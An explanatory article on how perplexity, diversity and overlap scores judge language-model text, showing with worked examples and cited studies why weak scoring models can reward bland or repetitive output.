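# Perplexity, diversity and overlap scores from weak language models, and when they reward bland text

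## How language models and reference texts are used to score writing

Automatic text-quality scores are numbers that a program computes from a piece of writing to stand in for a reader's judgment. Researchers apply them mostly to the output of language models, programs that produce text by predicting it a piece at a time. Some scores use a second language model and measure how well it predicts the writing. Others measure how varied the words are, or compare the writing with something a person wrote for the same task. All of these scores take little effort to run and are easy to repeat, but they may rate fluent text that says very little as highly as text that tells the reader something, or higher. Researchers disagree about how often this happens and how much it matters.

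Researchers often use these scores to show that changing a model's behaviour has not made its writing worse. In *Detoxification for LLM*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to make several existing models less toxic. They rewrote a dataset of hate speech to make it inoffensive, keeping as much of the meaning as they could, and trained the models further on the result. One was GPT2-XL, the largest version of a model that OpenAI released in 2019. They had it continue each of a set of statements about social groups 25 times, and used a classifier to detect toxic continuations. For the kinds of toxicity covered in training, the probability that at least one of the 25 continuations was toxic fell from 0.54 to 0.18.

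A model that produced only blank lines would score even better, so the team also evaluated the writing itself. They measured fluency with perplexity, which is how unpredictable the text is according to another model, LLaMA2-7B. Lower perplexity counted as better. They measured diversity with Dist-1, Dist-2 and Dist-3, which count distinct words, word pairs and word triples. They used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, to check that the model had kept its knowledge. They also ran earlier methods for comparison, including UNIDETOX.

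| GPT2-XL | Toxicity probability | Perplexity | Dist-1 | Dist-2 | Dist-3 | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.54 | 17.53 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 31.81% |
| After UNIDETOX | 0.42 | 11.30 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 31.61% |
| After the new method | 0.18 | 21.45 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 30.83% |

Shao and colleagues conclude that their own method gives up some text quality. But if higher perplexity means worse writing, then UNIDETOX made GPT2-XL's writing considerably better than the original model's, since perplexity fell by a third. Diversity also fell, by a fifth or more. The safer reading is that the continuations became more predictable, and we can't tell from the table whether they became better. The team lists the lack of systematic human evaluation among the study's limitations.

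An earlier experiment did include human readers. In *DExperts* (2021), Liu, Sap and colleagues steered GPT-2 Large away from toxic words during generation and tested it on 10,000 prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), a collection of 100,000 prompts built for this purpose. The probability of a toxic continuation fell from 0.520 to 0.128. Perplexity, computed with GPT-2 XL, rose by more than a quarter, from 25.45 to 32.41, but crowd workers who compared 240 pairs of continuations, one from the steered model and one from the original, rated the two equally fluent. The continuations were at most 20 tokens long, so there was little room for a fault to show.

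### Surprisal and perplexity

Before a language model can process text, software splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the tokens that came before. To generate text, a program draws a token from these probabilities, appends it and repeats. To score existing text, the program runs the model over the text and records the probability the model assigned to each token that appears. A scoring model is a model that is kept fixed and used this way to score other models' output.

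The surprisal of a token is the negative logarithm of its probability, so an unlikely token has a high surprisal. Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprisal over a text of N tokens:

PPL = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log p(token | earlier tokens) )

The lowest possible perplexity is 1, which a text gets when the scoring model gives every token a probability of 1. A perplexity of 10 means that each token was, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among ten equally likely tokens.

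Suppose a scoring model treats each word of "She moved to London" as one token and gives the four tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.4. Their surprisals are 0.69, 0.92, 0.69 and 0.92, which average 0.80, so the perplexity is 2.24. If the last word is instead "Tromsø", a town in northern Norway, and has a probability of 0.001, its surprisal is 6.91 and the perplexity of the sentence rises to 10. The new sentence scores more than four times worse, even though it is just as grammatical and more specific.

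Suppose next that a better-informed scoring model gives "Tromsø" a probability of 0.1 and leaves the other three probabilities unchanged. The perplexity falls to 3.16, which removes most of the penalty but is still above 2.24. Even a good scoring model usually leaves some penalty, because a word that tells the reader something is usually one that neither the reader nor the model could have predicted with certainty.

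The sentence is very short, which exaggerates the effect. In a text of a hundred tokens with the same average predictability, the same swap would raise perplexity by about 6 percent. A text that long would need many specific words, or a few extremely improbable ones, to score badly.

### Held-out and generative perplexity

The formula doesn't specify whose text is scored or which model supplies the probabilities. Researchers make these choices in two different ways and often call both results "perplexity".

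Held-out perplexity measures how well a model fits human writing, using the model's own probabilities on human text it has not seen. Generative perplexity uses a separate model's probabilities to score text that the model under test has produced. The appendix of *Beyond Masks* (2026) defines both with one equation, changing only the text and the model that scores it.

A low perplexity means something different when it is measured on a model's own output instead of held-out human text. Franca and Tong (2026) explain in *Hacking Generative Perplexity* that every model in a held-out comparison is scored on the same human text, so a lower perplexity can only come from a closer fit to that text. In a generative comparison, each model is scored on text it generated, so perplexity can also fall because a model's output has become narrower.

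Zekri, Uscidda and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Discrete Diffusion from Snapshots*, report both quantities for models they trained on the same web text. Their ordinary left-to-right model had a held-out perplexity of 20.49 and a generative perplexity of 56.82 under GPT-2 Large. They also trained diffusion language models, which start from noise or blanks and refine many positions of a text at once. One of these, UDLM, had the worst held-out perplexity of all their models, at most 36.82 (the method gives an upper bound for diffusion models), but its generative perplexity was low. Its output used a narrower range of words, which Zekri and colleagues take as a sign of cautious text with little variety.

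Generative perplexity is so common today mainly because of diffusion models. Finding the exact probability that such a model assigns to a text would require adding up every route by which the model could have produced it, and there are far too many. Researchers instead score the model's samples, typically with GPT-2 Large. In October 2026, *Looped Uniform Diffusion Language Models* (2026) still measured sample quality by perplexity under GPT-2 Large.

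Papers on toxicity use "perplexity" in both senses. The perplexities in the table above are generative. *Projecting Out the Malice* (2026), another detoxification paper, reports held-out perplexity on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. That figure measures how well the altered model still predicts encyclopedia prose and involves none of the model's own writing. The same paper uses "fluency" for a measure of repetition, while Liu and colleagues use it for generative perplexity. Readers therefore have to check how each paper defines its measures.

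### What makes a scoring model weak

A scoring model can be weak because it is small, old, or trained on a narrow range of text. By the standards of 2026, GPT-2 Large is all three. It has 774 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), while current models have many billions. Its training text, WebText, ends in 2017 and consists of web pages that Reddit users had linked to.

A small model stores fewer facts, so it gives a correct but uncommon name a low probability even if the name was in its training text. An old model's training text doesn't cover the people, products and events of later years, and a larger model with the same cutoff date would have the same gap. A model trained on a narrow range of text may give low probabilities to ordinary legal drafting, dialect or poetry.

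Some teams use stronger scorers. *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (2026) scores each model's output with a larger model from the same family, such as Llama 3.1-70B for Llama 3.1-8B, and reports a perplexity of 4.13 for an unaltered model. Liu and colleagues report 25.45 for unaltered GPT-2. This gap does not show that the prose is six times better, because the scoring models, the tokens averaged over and the sampling settings all differ. Perplexities are comparable only when they come from the same scorer under the same conditions.

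Perplexity also depends on how closely the scoring model is related to the model that wrote the text. Shao and colleagues used LLaMA2-7B to score several models, including LLaMA2-7B itself. Its unaltered output had a perplexity of 7.46, against 17.53 for GPT2-XL. LLaMA2-7B may well write better, but part of the gap would exist anyway, because sampling from a model mostly produces sequences to which that model gives high probability.

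Most machine-written text that people read now comes from assistants, which differ from raw text predictors such as GPT-2. Post-training turns a raw predictor into an assistant, using examples of good answers and human preferences. Preference data record which of two responses a person, or sometimes another model, chose as better. Developers fit a reward model to these data so that it gives any response a number for quality, and they then train the assistant to get higher numbers. A reward model's scores therefore reflect, well or badly, what people chose. An LLM judge is a language model that researchers ask in words to rate or compare texts, so it is at least asked about quality. A scoring model is given no such question and only outputs a probability, which the researcher then interprets.

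### Overlap with a reference text

Summarization and translation tasks often have a reference text, which a person wrote for the same input. Overlap scores measure how much an output shares with this reference. Most count the n-grams, or runs of n words, that appear in both texts.

BLEU, the standard score in machine translation for many years, is a form of precision based on the fraction of the output's n-grams that also occur in the reference. It usually takes the geometric mean of the precision for runs of one to four words, lets each n-gram in the reference match only once, and lowers the score of very short outputs, which could otherwise reach high precision with very little text. ROUGE, common in summarization, mainly measures recall. ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 give the fraction of the reference's words and word pairs, respectively, that appear in the output. ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence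 of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed.

BLEU and ROUGE have no way to detect a paraphrase. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) compares two candidates with the reference "people like foreign cars". The first, "consumers prefer imported cars", means nearly the same thing but shares only one word with the reference, while the second, "people like visiting places abroad", shares two words but means something else. BLEU scores the second higher. ROUGE-1 would too, because the second contains two of the reference's four words and the first contains one.

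Their remedy, BERTScore, replaces exact matches with degrees of similarity. A model called BERT turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the token in its context, so that tokens used in similar ways get similar lists. The method then proceeds as follows:

- For each token in the reference, find the most similar token in the output, by the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings. The average of these best similarities is the recall, R.
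- Do the same from each token in the output to the reference. That average is the precision, P.
- Combine them as F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

Zhang and colleagues tested BERTScore on the outputs of 363 translation and captioning systems and found that it agreed with human judgments better than earlier metrics. It handles paraphrase, but it still measures similarity to one reference text. An output that includes a true and useful detail missing from the reference will tend to lose precision under both BLEU and BERTScore. None of the three scores measures factual accuracy, so a mistake in the reference counts as correct.

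### Counting variety

Diversity scores don't need a reference text, and most don't need a second model. The type-token ratio is the number of different words in a text divided by the total number of words. Distinct-n (Dist-n in tables) applies the same ratio to n-grams. "The dog saw the cat" has four different words out of five, for a type-token ratio of 0.8, and all four of its word pairs are different, for a Distinct-2 of 1. Neither score measures whether the words make sense together, and both fall as a text gets longer, because common words repeat. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) reports this effect on a score that adds up the distinct share of runs of one, two, three and four words, with a maximum of 4. Full news articles scored 2.64, while the first three sentences of the same articles scored 3.04.

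Unigram entropy measures how evenly a text spreads its use over different tokens:

H = −Σ p(w) log p(w)

Here p(w) is the fraction of the text's tokens that are w, and the sum runs over every distinct token. A text that repeats one word has an entropy of zero. Entropy does not depend on word order or on other samples from the same model. Franca and Tong built a generator that cycles through the 400 most common tokens of a web corpus and prints the identical sequence every time. Its output had an entropy of 5.93, higher than the 5.48 of real web text, and a perplexity of 19.6 under GPT-2 Large, close to the real text's 17.1.

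Entropy within a single output measures within-sample diversity. Across-sample diversity, or how much outputs differ from one another, requires other metrics, such as Self-BLEU. Self-BLEU computes each output's BLEU score with all the other outputs as references, then averages the results, so a lower value means more variety. *Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended Text Generation* (2021) notes that the computation grows with the square of the number of texts. Like BLEU, Self-BLEU handles paraphrase poorly, so a hundred outputs that make the same point in different words will look diverse.

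Average embedding similarity is meant to catch that case by comparing the outputs' embeddings in pairs, but it can be too coarse. When *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* applied a BERTScore version to news summaries, the journalists' reference summaries scored 0.683 and GPT-4's scored 0.684, and all six models compared scored between 0.667 and 0.702. Distinct-n can measure either kind of diversity, depending on whether the researcher counts distinct n-grams within each output or across many pooled outputs. Liu and colleagues count over the 25 continuations of each prompt, which mixes the two.

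The 2020 survey *Evaluation of Text Generation* notes that researchers seldom use diversity scores alone, because increasing variety can lower quality and some tasks call for little variety.

### Bland, repetitive and broken text

Bland text is fluent and predictable but carries little specific information. An invented film review might read, "The film has an interesting story and strong performances, and many viewers will enjoy it." The sentence has no errors or repeated phrases, but it could describe many films. Repetitive text keeps using the same words, and broken text is incoherent. People call any of the three "degenerate" or "low quality", but they affect the scores differently.

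Repetition lowers perplexity, because once a phrase has occurred a few times, a scoring model gives it a high probability of occurring again. Tanaka, Akamatsu and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Language Models as Open Quantum Systems*, tested a procedure that lets a diffusion model erase and redo words during generation. When they switched it on halfway through, perplexity under GPT-2 Large fell from 33.12 to 27.52, and an LLM judge scored the revised text at 62.0 percent against the original, where 50 is a tie. When they switched it on near the start, perplexity fell to 12.24, but the judge's score fell to 53.3 percent and repeated seven-token sequences became more frequent. According to *Generative Frontiers* (2026), the field began to report unigram entropy alongside perplexity because of failures like this.

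Broken text usually has both high perplexity and high entropy. *UNIFUSION* (2026) compares a readable sample, which has a perplexity of 98 and an entropy of 5.26, with one that looks like noise, which has a perplexity of 494 and an entropy of 5.51. A ranking by entropy alone, with higher entropy counted as better, would have put the noisy sample first.

Bland text passes both checks. Its perplexity is low, which counts in its favour, and its entropy can be normal, because the film review above uses as many different words as a good one would. A review that named the director, the town and the scene that went wrong would have a higher perplexity, but so would a review with scrambled grammar. A researcher can't tell from perplexity alone whether specific detail or bad grammar raised it.

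## The case for a small fixed scoring model

This ambiguity matters less to a researcher who only wants to know whether an experiment has wrecked a model's writing. Many recent experiments use activation steering, which adds a vector to the numbers a model computes as it processes text, to push its output in some direction. If the push is too strong, the text becomes incoherent. *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering* (Suri, Anand and Bhaskar, 2025) prints a sample from one of its stronger settings that includes the words "things things terrible things, things horrible, weather weather". GPT-2 stores few facts, but giving most text like this a low probability doesn't require any.

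A small public model suits this purpose well because it can score a text in a single pass, while human ratings take far more work. In *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020) had five crowd workers label each of 1,477 replies to put one version of their chatbot through a standard test, which comes to more than 7,000 labels.

A fixed scoring model will also give the same text the same score next year, and anyone can download the model and check. An LLM judge's answer can change with the wording of the question. In *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026) used three wordings to ask a judge which of two answers put more emphasis on a given value, such as scientific accuracy or social justice. The judge preferred one method's answers in 20 of 50 pairs under the first wording, 24 under the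 second and 33 under the third. A scoring model takes no instructions, so its scores can't vary in this way.

The scoring model is also separate from the system under test. If a steered model scored its own output, the steering would affect the score as well as the text. A separate, frozen model avoids this, and nobody could have trained a model from 2019 to favour the output of one from 2026.

Finally, people who report these scores usually claim only that their intervention did no gross damage, and the realistic alternative is sometimes no check at all. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier evaluation of steering that covered 17 safety datasets but never tested whether the steered text was coherent.

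### Scoring models in alignment papers

In 2021, Liu and colleagues scored text from GPT-2 Large with GPT-2 XL, a model from the same family and about twice the size. GPT-2 XL is weak by today's standards, but it was not weak relative to the text it scored. *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation* (2022) tested ways to make a model state fewer falsehoods. It used a scoring model with 1.3 billion parameters, the same number as the model that generated the text.

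By 2025, the scoring model could be much weaker than the model it scored. Suri and colleagues used GPT-2 to score text from Gemma-2-9B, which has six times as many parameters as even the largest GPT-2. They steered Gemma to try to stop it from reciting the opening lines of 40 well-known novels, choosing the layer, direction and strength of the steering at random in each of 100 experiments. On average, steering raised perplexity to 1.9 times its normal level. The ratio was 2.17 for an early layer and about 1.8 for the two later layers they tried.

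Steering at the early layer also did the most harm by other measures. On a paraphrasing task, it cut METEOR, an overlap score that also accepts synonyms, from 33.61 to 13.94. GPT-2's perplexity scores therefore correctly identified the most harmful setting, which is what its defenders need them to do. Suri and colleagues describe the average rise in perplexity as "slight degradation", which is hard to reconcile with a METEOR score that fell by more than half at one layer and by at least a third at the others.

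*VISPA* (Zheng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) steers a model towards several human values in turn and combines the resulting comments into one answer. The paper reports a perplexity of 16.05 for steered text and 13.98 for unsteered text and calls the difference "minimal degradation", without naming the scoring model. Its default method produced gibberish 0.7 percent of the time but had a repetition rate of 17.3 percent, and repetition tends to lower perplexity.

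Pan and colleagues also steer models towards particular values, and they developed a correction that stops steering towards one value from affecting others. Their scoring model was the model they were steering, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with the steering switched off, so it was fixed but not independent. The unsteered answers were bound to score well because the same model had generated them by choosing its most probable token at every step. Pan and colleagues note that the figures are meaningful only relative to one another. They also asked GPT-4o to rate fluency from 1 to 5. The average was 4.16 without steering, 3.98 with ordinary steering and 4.00 with their correction.

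| Study | Writer | Scoring model | Perplexity, before → after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | GPT-2 Large | GPT-2 XL | 25.45 → 32.41 | +27% |
| *Factuality Enhanced Language Models* | 1.3B model | 1.3B model | 12.0 → 1.9 to 4.1 | −66% to −84% |
| Suri and colleagues | Gemma-2-9B | GPT-2 | average ratio of 1.9 | +90% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B | not named | 13.98 → 16.05 | +15% |
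| Pan and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B | the same model, unsteered | 2.27 → 2.60 | +15% |

A fixed scoring model lets readers compare results across papers on diffusion models, where GPT-2 Large is the usual choice, but alignment papers don't share a scoring model. They also don't agree on how large a rise in perplexity counts as damage. One team calls a 15 percent rise minimal and another calls a 90 percent rise slight, while *Factuality Enhanced Language Models* takes a fall of two thirds or more as evidence that its methods "do not harm the fluency". That last inference is the weakest, because text with a perplexity as low as 1.9 may well be repetitive, though the paper does report repetition separately.

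Herbster and colleagues provide better support for the practice. They instructed Llama-3.3-70B to lie or to be cold towards users, then used steering to restore honesty or compassion. An LLM judge rated the coherence of the results from 0 to 100. As a second measure, they computed the average surprisal of the first 50 tokens under the unsteered model, given the well-behaved version of the instructions. For most combinations of method and trait, surprisal was lowest near the steering strength they had already selected using the judge's ratings. The exception was the simplest method when used to restore honesty.

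The agreement is encouraging, but the second measure reflects more than fluency. A fluent lie would also have high surprisal under a model instructed to be honest, so low surprisal partly shows that the steering worked.

### Held-out perplexity and ratings of a chatbot

The best-known evidence that perplexity tracks human opinion is the chatbot study by Adiwardana and colleagues. They trained Meena, a 2.6-billion-parameter model, on 40 billion words of public social media conversations. They also trained many versions that differed, for example, in number of layers and length of training, and compared each version's held-out perplexity with human ratings of its replies.

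The team designed the ratings to catch bland text. For each reply, workers decided whether it made sense in context and, if it did, whether it was specific to that context. If someone says "I love tennis", the reply "That's nice" makes sense but would fit dozens of other conversations, while a reply about Roger Federer is specific. To show why the second question was needed, the team built a bot that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". Workers found 70 percent of its replies sensible, compared with 62 percent for DialoGPT, a real chatbot. None of the bot's replies counted as specific, so when the team averaged the percentages for sensible and specific replies, DialoGPT scored 51 and the bot scored 35.

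Versions of Meena with lower perplexity were rated more sensible and more specific. On the fixed set of conversations, a straight line based on perplexity alone accounted for 93 percent of the variation between versions in sensibleness (R² = 0.93) and 94 percent in specificity. When workers chatted freely with the bots, R² for the combined score was also 0.93. The best version had a perplexity of 10.2 and a combined score of 72 percent, while people scored 86 percent. Adiwardana and colleagues were surprised by the strength of the relationship because earlier research had found that scores such as BLEU correlated poorly with human ratings of dialogue.

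The study measured perplexity by how well each version predicted replies that people had written, so its finding that lower perplexity went with more specific replies doesn't refute the worry about bland text. Suppose a human reply in the test data mentions Federer. A model that gives high probability only to replies like "That's nice" will give the name a low probability, which raises its held-out perplexity. To do well, it has to learn which specific things people are likely to bring up. Generative perplexity is instead computed by a separate model on the replies a model writes itself. It rewards a model that always writes "That's nice", because that reply is easy to predict.

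In the same study, ranking a model's own replies by likelihood put the dull ones first. The team asked the version with a held-out perplexity of 10.2 why it liked the ocean, and generated ten replies from it with each of two methods. Beam search, which looks for the most probable reply by extending several promising candidates at once, produced "Why don't you like the ocean?" and a series of near-copies of "I don't like the ocean. I love it." Random sampling produced answers about snorkeling, studying marine biology in Hawaii and growing up in the desert. Every beam-search reply had a higher likelihood per token than any of the sampled ones.

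*Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (2020), which describes a rival chatbot from Facebook, notes that two models with the same perplexity "can give vastly different results" if they choose their tokens differently. Adiwardana's team used the same method for every version in the comparison with human ratings, drawing 20 random replies and returning the most probable one. Likelihood therefore helped choose the text, but only among candidates that random sampling had already made varied.

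To rely on the Meena result, a researcher would have to measure the altered model's perplexity on human text, as the detoxification paper that used WikiText did. The Meena result does not support any of the generative figures in the table above.

### Perplexity before and after a correction

Grammar correction provides evidence about generative perplexity itself. Islam and Magnani (2021), in *Is this the end of the gold standard?*, proposed the Scribendi Score, named after the editing company where both worked on it. It uses GPT-2, with no further training, to judge whether a program has improved a sentence:

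- If the program leaves the sentence unchanged, it gets 0.
- If the new sentence has the same or a higher perplexity, the program gets −1.
- If perplexity falls, the score checks that the new sentence still resembles the old one, using two measures of similarity in spelling and wording. The program gets +1 if either is at least 80 percent, and −1 otherwise.

A program's total is the sum of its sentence scores. Islam and Magnani calculated totals for 12 correction programs, which had each processed 1,312 sentences, and compared them with two existing human rankings of the same programs. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement.

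| Score | Basis | Correlation, first ranking | Correlation, second ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| M2 | human corrections | 0.429 | 0.674 |
| GLEU | human corrections | 0.555 | 0.846 |
| Scribendi | GPT-2 and similarity checks | 0.780 | 0.951 |
| SOME | training on human ratings | 0.824 | 0.975 |

For the first ranking, agreement between people ranged from 0.73 to 0.81, so the Scribendi Score did about as well as another person would. Twelve programs is a small sample, but the result is impressive for a model not trained on the task.

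The design probably explains much of this success. A sentence and its correction say nearly the same thing, so a rare name appears in both and raises both perplexities. Most of the remaining difference comes from the grammar. A weak scoring model should do best in this situation, unlike in a steering experiment, where the two answers may contain different facts.

Islam and Magnani also use only the direction of the change in perplexity, because its size turned out to mean little. Adding the missing "s" in "People get certain disease because of genetic changes" lowered perplexity from 148.57 to 80.62. A similar one-letter correction to another sentence lowered it only from 52.92 to 44.09. Alignment papers, by contrast, interpret the size of the change when they call a rise slight or minimal.

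The similarity check is necessary because, as Islam and Magnani explain, scores built on language models favour repetition. Given "He is going school", a faulty program might return "He" six times. SOME gave this useless output 0.87. Islam and Magnani's own score rejects it only because it no longer resembles the original sentence.

### What the practice assumes

A small scoring model is a reliable check only if the likelihood it assigns tracks human judgment over the range in which researchers use it. That range is narrower than the gap between prose and gibberish. In the table of alignment papers, three of the four increases in perplexity are below 30 percent, and the texts compared are mostly readable. The evidence is thin for differences of this size. Liu and colleagues found a 27 percent rise that crowd workers did not notice, at least in passages of 20 tokens. In the study by Pan and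 colleagues, a 15 percent rise came with a drop of 0.16 points in rated fluency on a five-point scale. People seem to prefer likelier text up to a point, so a researcher would need to know that both texts fall below that point before treating the one with lower perplexity as better.

The practice also assumes that damaged text has high perplexity, which is true of incoherent text but not of repetitive text. In *Mirostat*, Basu, Ramachandran and Keskar (2020) produced both faults in long texts by changing how many of its most probable tokens a model could choose from. When it could choose from only a few, perplexity fell as the text went on and the model began to repeat itself. When it could choose from many, perplexity rose and the text became incoherent. They found a nearly linear relation between average surprisal and repetition.

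A check for damage would therefore have to treat an unusual fall in perplexity as a warning, just like an unusual rise. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) similarly argues that generated text should have about the same perplexity as human text, not the lowest possible. Most of the alignment papers above compare steered text only with the model's unsteered output and count lower perplexity as better. If steering made the model vaguer but left its grammar intact, perplexity would probably fall, and the researchers would record an improvement.

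## The case that predictable text is not good text

A model that writes vaguer text can get a better score because generative perplexity partly measures how varied the model's output is. The argument uses three probability distributions over whole texts. P gives the probability that a person would write each text, G the probability that the generator under test would produce it, and R the probability that a scoring model assigns to it.

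The entropy of a source is the average surprisal of its texts under its own probabilities:

H(P) = −Σ P(x) log P(x)

Unigram entropy applies the same formula to the tokens inside one text, whereas here x runs over every possible text. A source that could produce many texts with similar probability has a high entropy, and one that always produces the same text has an entropy of zero. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how poorly one distribution stands in for another. It is zero if the two are identical and positive otherwise:

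KL(P‖R) = Σ P(x) log [P(x) / R(x)]

For any text, −log R(x) equals −log P(x) plus log [P(x) / R(x)]. Averaging both sides over human text gives the cross-entropy behind held-out perplexity. Averaging over the generator's text, with G in place of P, gives the one behind generative perplexity:

- Held-out cross-entropy = H(P) + KL(P‖R)
- Generative cross-entropy = H(G) + KL(G‖R)

Perplexity is either sum divided by the number of tokens, then exponentiated. In a held-out comparison, R is the model under test and H(P) is the same for every model. In a generative comparison, R is the fixed scorer and G changes, so a lower score can come from closer agreement with R or from less variety. Franca and Tong point out that the sum doesn't distinguish between the two.

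A small loss of variety can hide a loss of fluency in perplexity scores. *Generative Frontiers* shows that if entropy per token falls by δ while the divergence stays the same, perplexity falls by a factor of e^δ. Two of the steering papers reported 15 percent rises in perplexity, which correspond to only 0.14 nats per token. If steering made a model's text less fluent but also lowered its entropy by that amount, the two effects could cancel, and perplexity would not change.

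### The best possible score

A generator G gets the best (lowest) possible generative cross-entropy by always producing x*, the most probable text under the scoring model R. Generative cross-entropy is an average of −log R(x) weighted by G(x), and an average can't be lower than the smallest value in it, which here is −log R(x*). G reaches that minimum if it always produces x*, and any chance of producing a less probable text makes the score worse.

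In the simplest example, people produce one of two outputs, the first 60 percent of the time and the second 40 percent. The scoring model has learned these probabilities exactly, so P and R are both (0.6, 0.4). The table compares three generators, and its last column scores the human text with each generator's own probabilities.

| How often the generator gives the first output | H(G) | KL(G‖R) | Generative cross-entropy | Held-out cross-entropy |
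|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.673 | 0 | 0.673 | 0.673 |
| 80% | 0.500 | 0.092 | 0.592 | 0.778 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.511 | 0.511 | infinite |

The first generator reproduces human behaviour perfectly and gets the worst generative score. The last one gets the best score, although it never produces something that people produce 40 percent of the time. It diverges most from the scorer, but its low entropy improves its score more than the divergence worsens it.

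Held-out cross-entropy ranks the three in the opposite order. It averages over text people write, so it heavily penalizes a model for giving any of that text a low probability. Generative cross-entropy averages over the generator's own output and so doesn't penalize it for what it leaves out. Franca and Tong also show that generative cross-entropy falls linearly as a generator moves from copying the scorer towards always producing one text, so even a small step in that direction improves the score.

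Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, used an exact search to find the most probable response of LLaMA-7B, a raw text predictor, to each of 1,000 instructions. For 70.7 percent of the instructions, that response was empty. Most of the other instructions asked for a fact with a single answer. When a request has many good answers, the model divides its probability among them, so each may be less probable than a rare fault that always takes the same form, such as an empty response.

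Better training wouldn't necessarily help. Yoshida and colleagues imagine a scientific paper with 2^100 equally good possible abstracts, and training data in which one example in a trillion is instead one of ten bad outputs. A perfectly trained model would correctly give each bad output a higher probability than any single good abstract, even though sampling from the model would almost never produce a bad output.

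However, when the team fixed the length at values up to 12 tokens, the most probable text from smaller translation and story-writing models was nearly always fluent, provided there was room for a full sentence. The proof holds whether or not that text is fluent, since a generator that returned the same fluent sentence every time would also be collapsed.

### Ignorance and information

The same algebra separates two reasons why a scoring model R might mark down good writing. Let Q be a source of good text, such as a well-informed journalist. The average negative log-probability that R assigns to the journalist's text is H(Q) + KL(Q‖R), where H(Q) is the entropy of the journalist's writing and KL(Q‖R) measures how far R's predictions diverge from it.

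The divergence is the extra surprisal that arises because R differs from the probabilities with which the journalist writes. It shrinks as the scorer gets better at predicting this kind of text. The entropy is the information in the text, the surprisal that would remain even if R matched those probabilities exactly.

In the sentence about moving to Tromsø, suppose the better-informed scorer's 0.1 is the right probability for the town, given the words before it. Then 2.30 of the weak scorer's 6.91 nats measure the information the town's name carries, and the other 4.61 come from the scorer's lack of knowledge.

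Research on how language models improve with size divides held-out loss in the same way. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) models loss as the sum of a reducible part, which shrinks as training compute increases, and a constant part, which estimates the entropy of the data. *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Neural Scaling Laws* (2024) notes that even an omniscient predictor has a loss above zero.

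A hypothetical example shows how much a better scorer could help. Suppose a bland writer has an entropy of 2 nats per token and a more specific writer has 3. A weak scorer's prediction errors might add 0.1 nats for the bland writer, whose phrases are common, and 0.5 for the specific one, giving perplexities of 8.2 and 33.1. A scorer that predicted both writers as well as possible would still give them 7.4 and 20.1. The specific writer's perplexity would fall from about 4.1 times the bland writer's to 2.7 times, and better prediction could not reduce the ratio further.

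How much information a text carries for a scoring model depends on what the model has already read. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) notes that extra context never increases entropy. A summary that mentions Tromsø may be surprising on its own, but much less surprising to a model that has just processed the article being summarized. Researchers who score an answer without its prompt or source therefore make specific details look more surprising than necessary.

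Entropy also measures how unpredictable a choice is, whether or not the choice affects the meaning. A toss-up between "start" and "begin" adds as much entropy as a toss-up between two towns, and random letters add more than either. The argument therefore gives no reason to prefer surprising text, but it does imply that, among grammatical texts, low perplexity may reflect a lack of content.

### A theorem about confident mistakes

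Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) prove in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* that held-out perplexity can miss errors too, although it looks safe on this analysis. In their main task, a model reads a string of 0s and 1s and has to copy it, and they compute the model's own perplexity on the correct answer.

Suppose a model correctly copies every prefix of some infinite string, giving each correct bit a probability of at least 1 − γ. By the theorem, for any positive margin and every sufficiently large length, there is another string of that length that the model copies wrongly, even though the model's average surprisal on it is below −log(1 − γ) plus that margin. If γ is zero, meaning the model is certain about the first string, its perplexity on the miscopied strings approaches the minimum of 1 as their length grows.

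The second string is the first with one bit flipped. The proof relies on *Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (Pasten, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025), which proved that changing a small enough fraction of a prompt, but not its last token, can change a model's next-token probabilities only slightly. One bit is a tiny fraction of a long string, so the model reproduces the original string and gets the flipped bit wrong. The error has a high surprisal, but perplexity averages it over the whole string. If the model gives the flipped bit a probability of 0.01 in a string of 1,000 bits and is certain about all the others, its perplexity is 1.005.

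The theorem covers decoder-only Transformers, the design behind most current language models. It requires "compact" position embeddings, meaning the numbers that encode a token's position stay within fixed bounds however long the text gets. Most common schemes meet this requirement. The theorem also assumes that the model always outputs its most probable token and that its probabilities never fall below a fixed minimum.

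Experiments agree with the theory, at least on simple strings. Pasten and colleagues gave several language models a string of 190 zeros and changed one zero at random, repeating this 100 times. The change never altered any model's next token. Veličković and colleagues compared a string of zeros with the same string ending in a 1. As the strings got longer, the two perplexities converged, while the probability of correctly copying the second string collapsed. The pattern was clear in a small model trained to copy and noisier in Gemma 3 4B.

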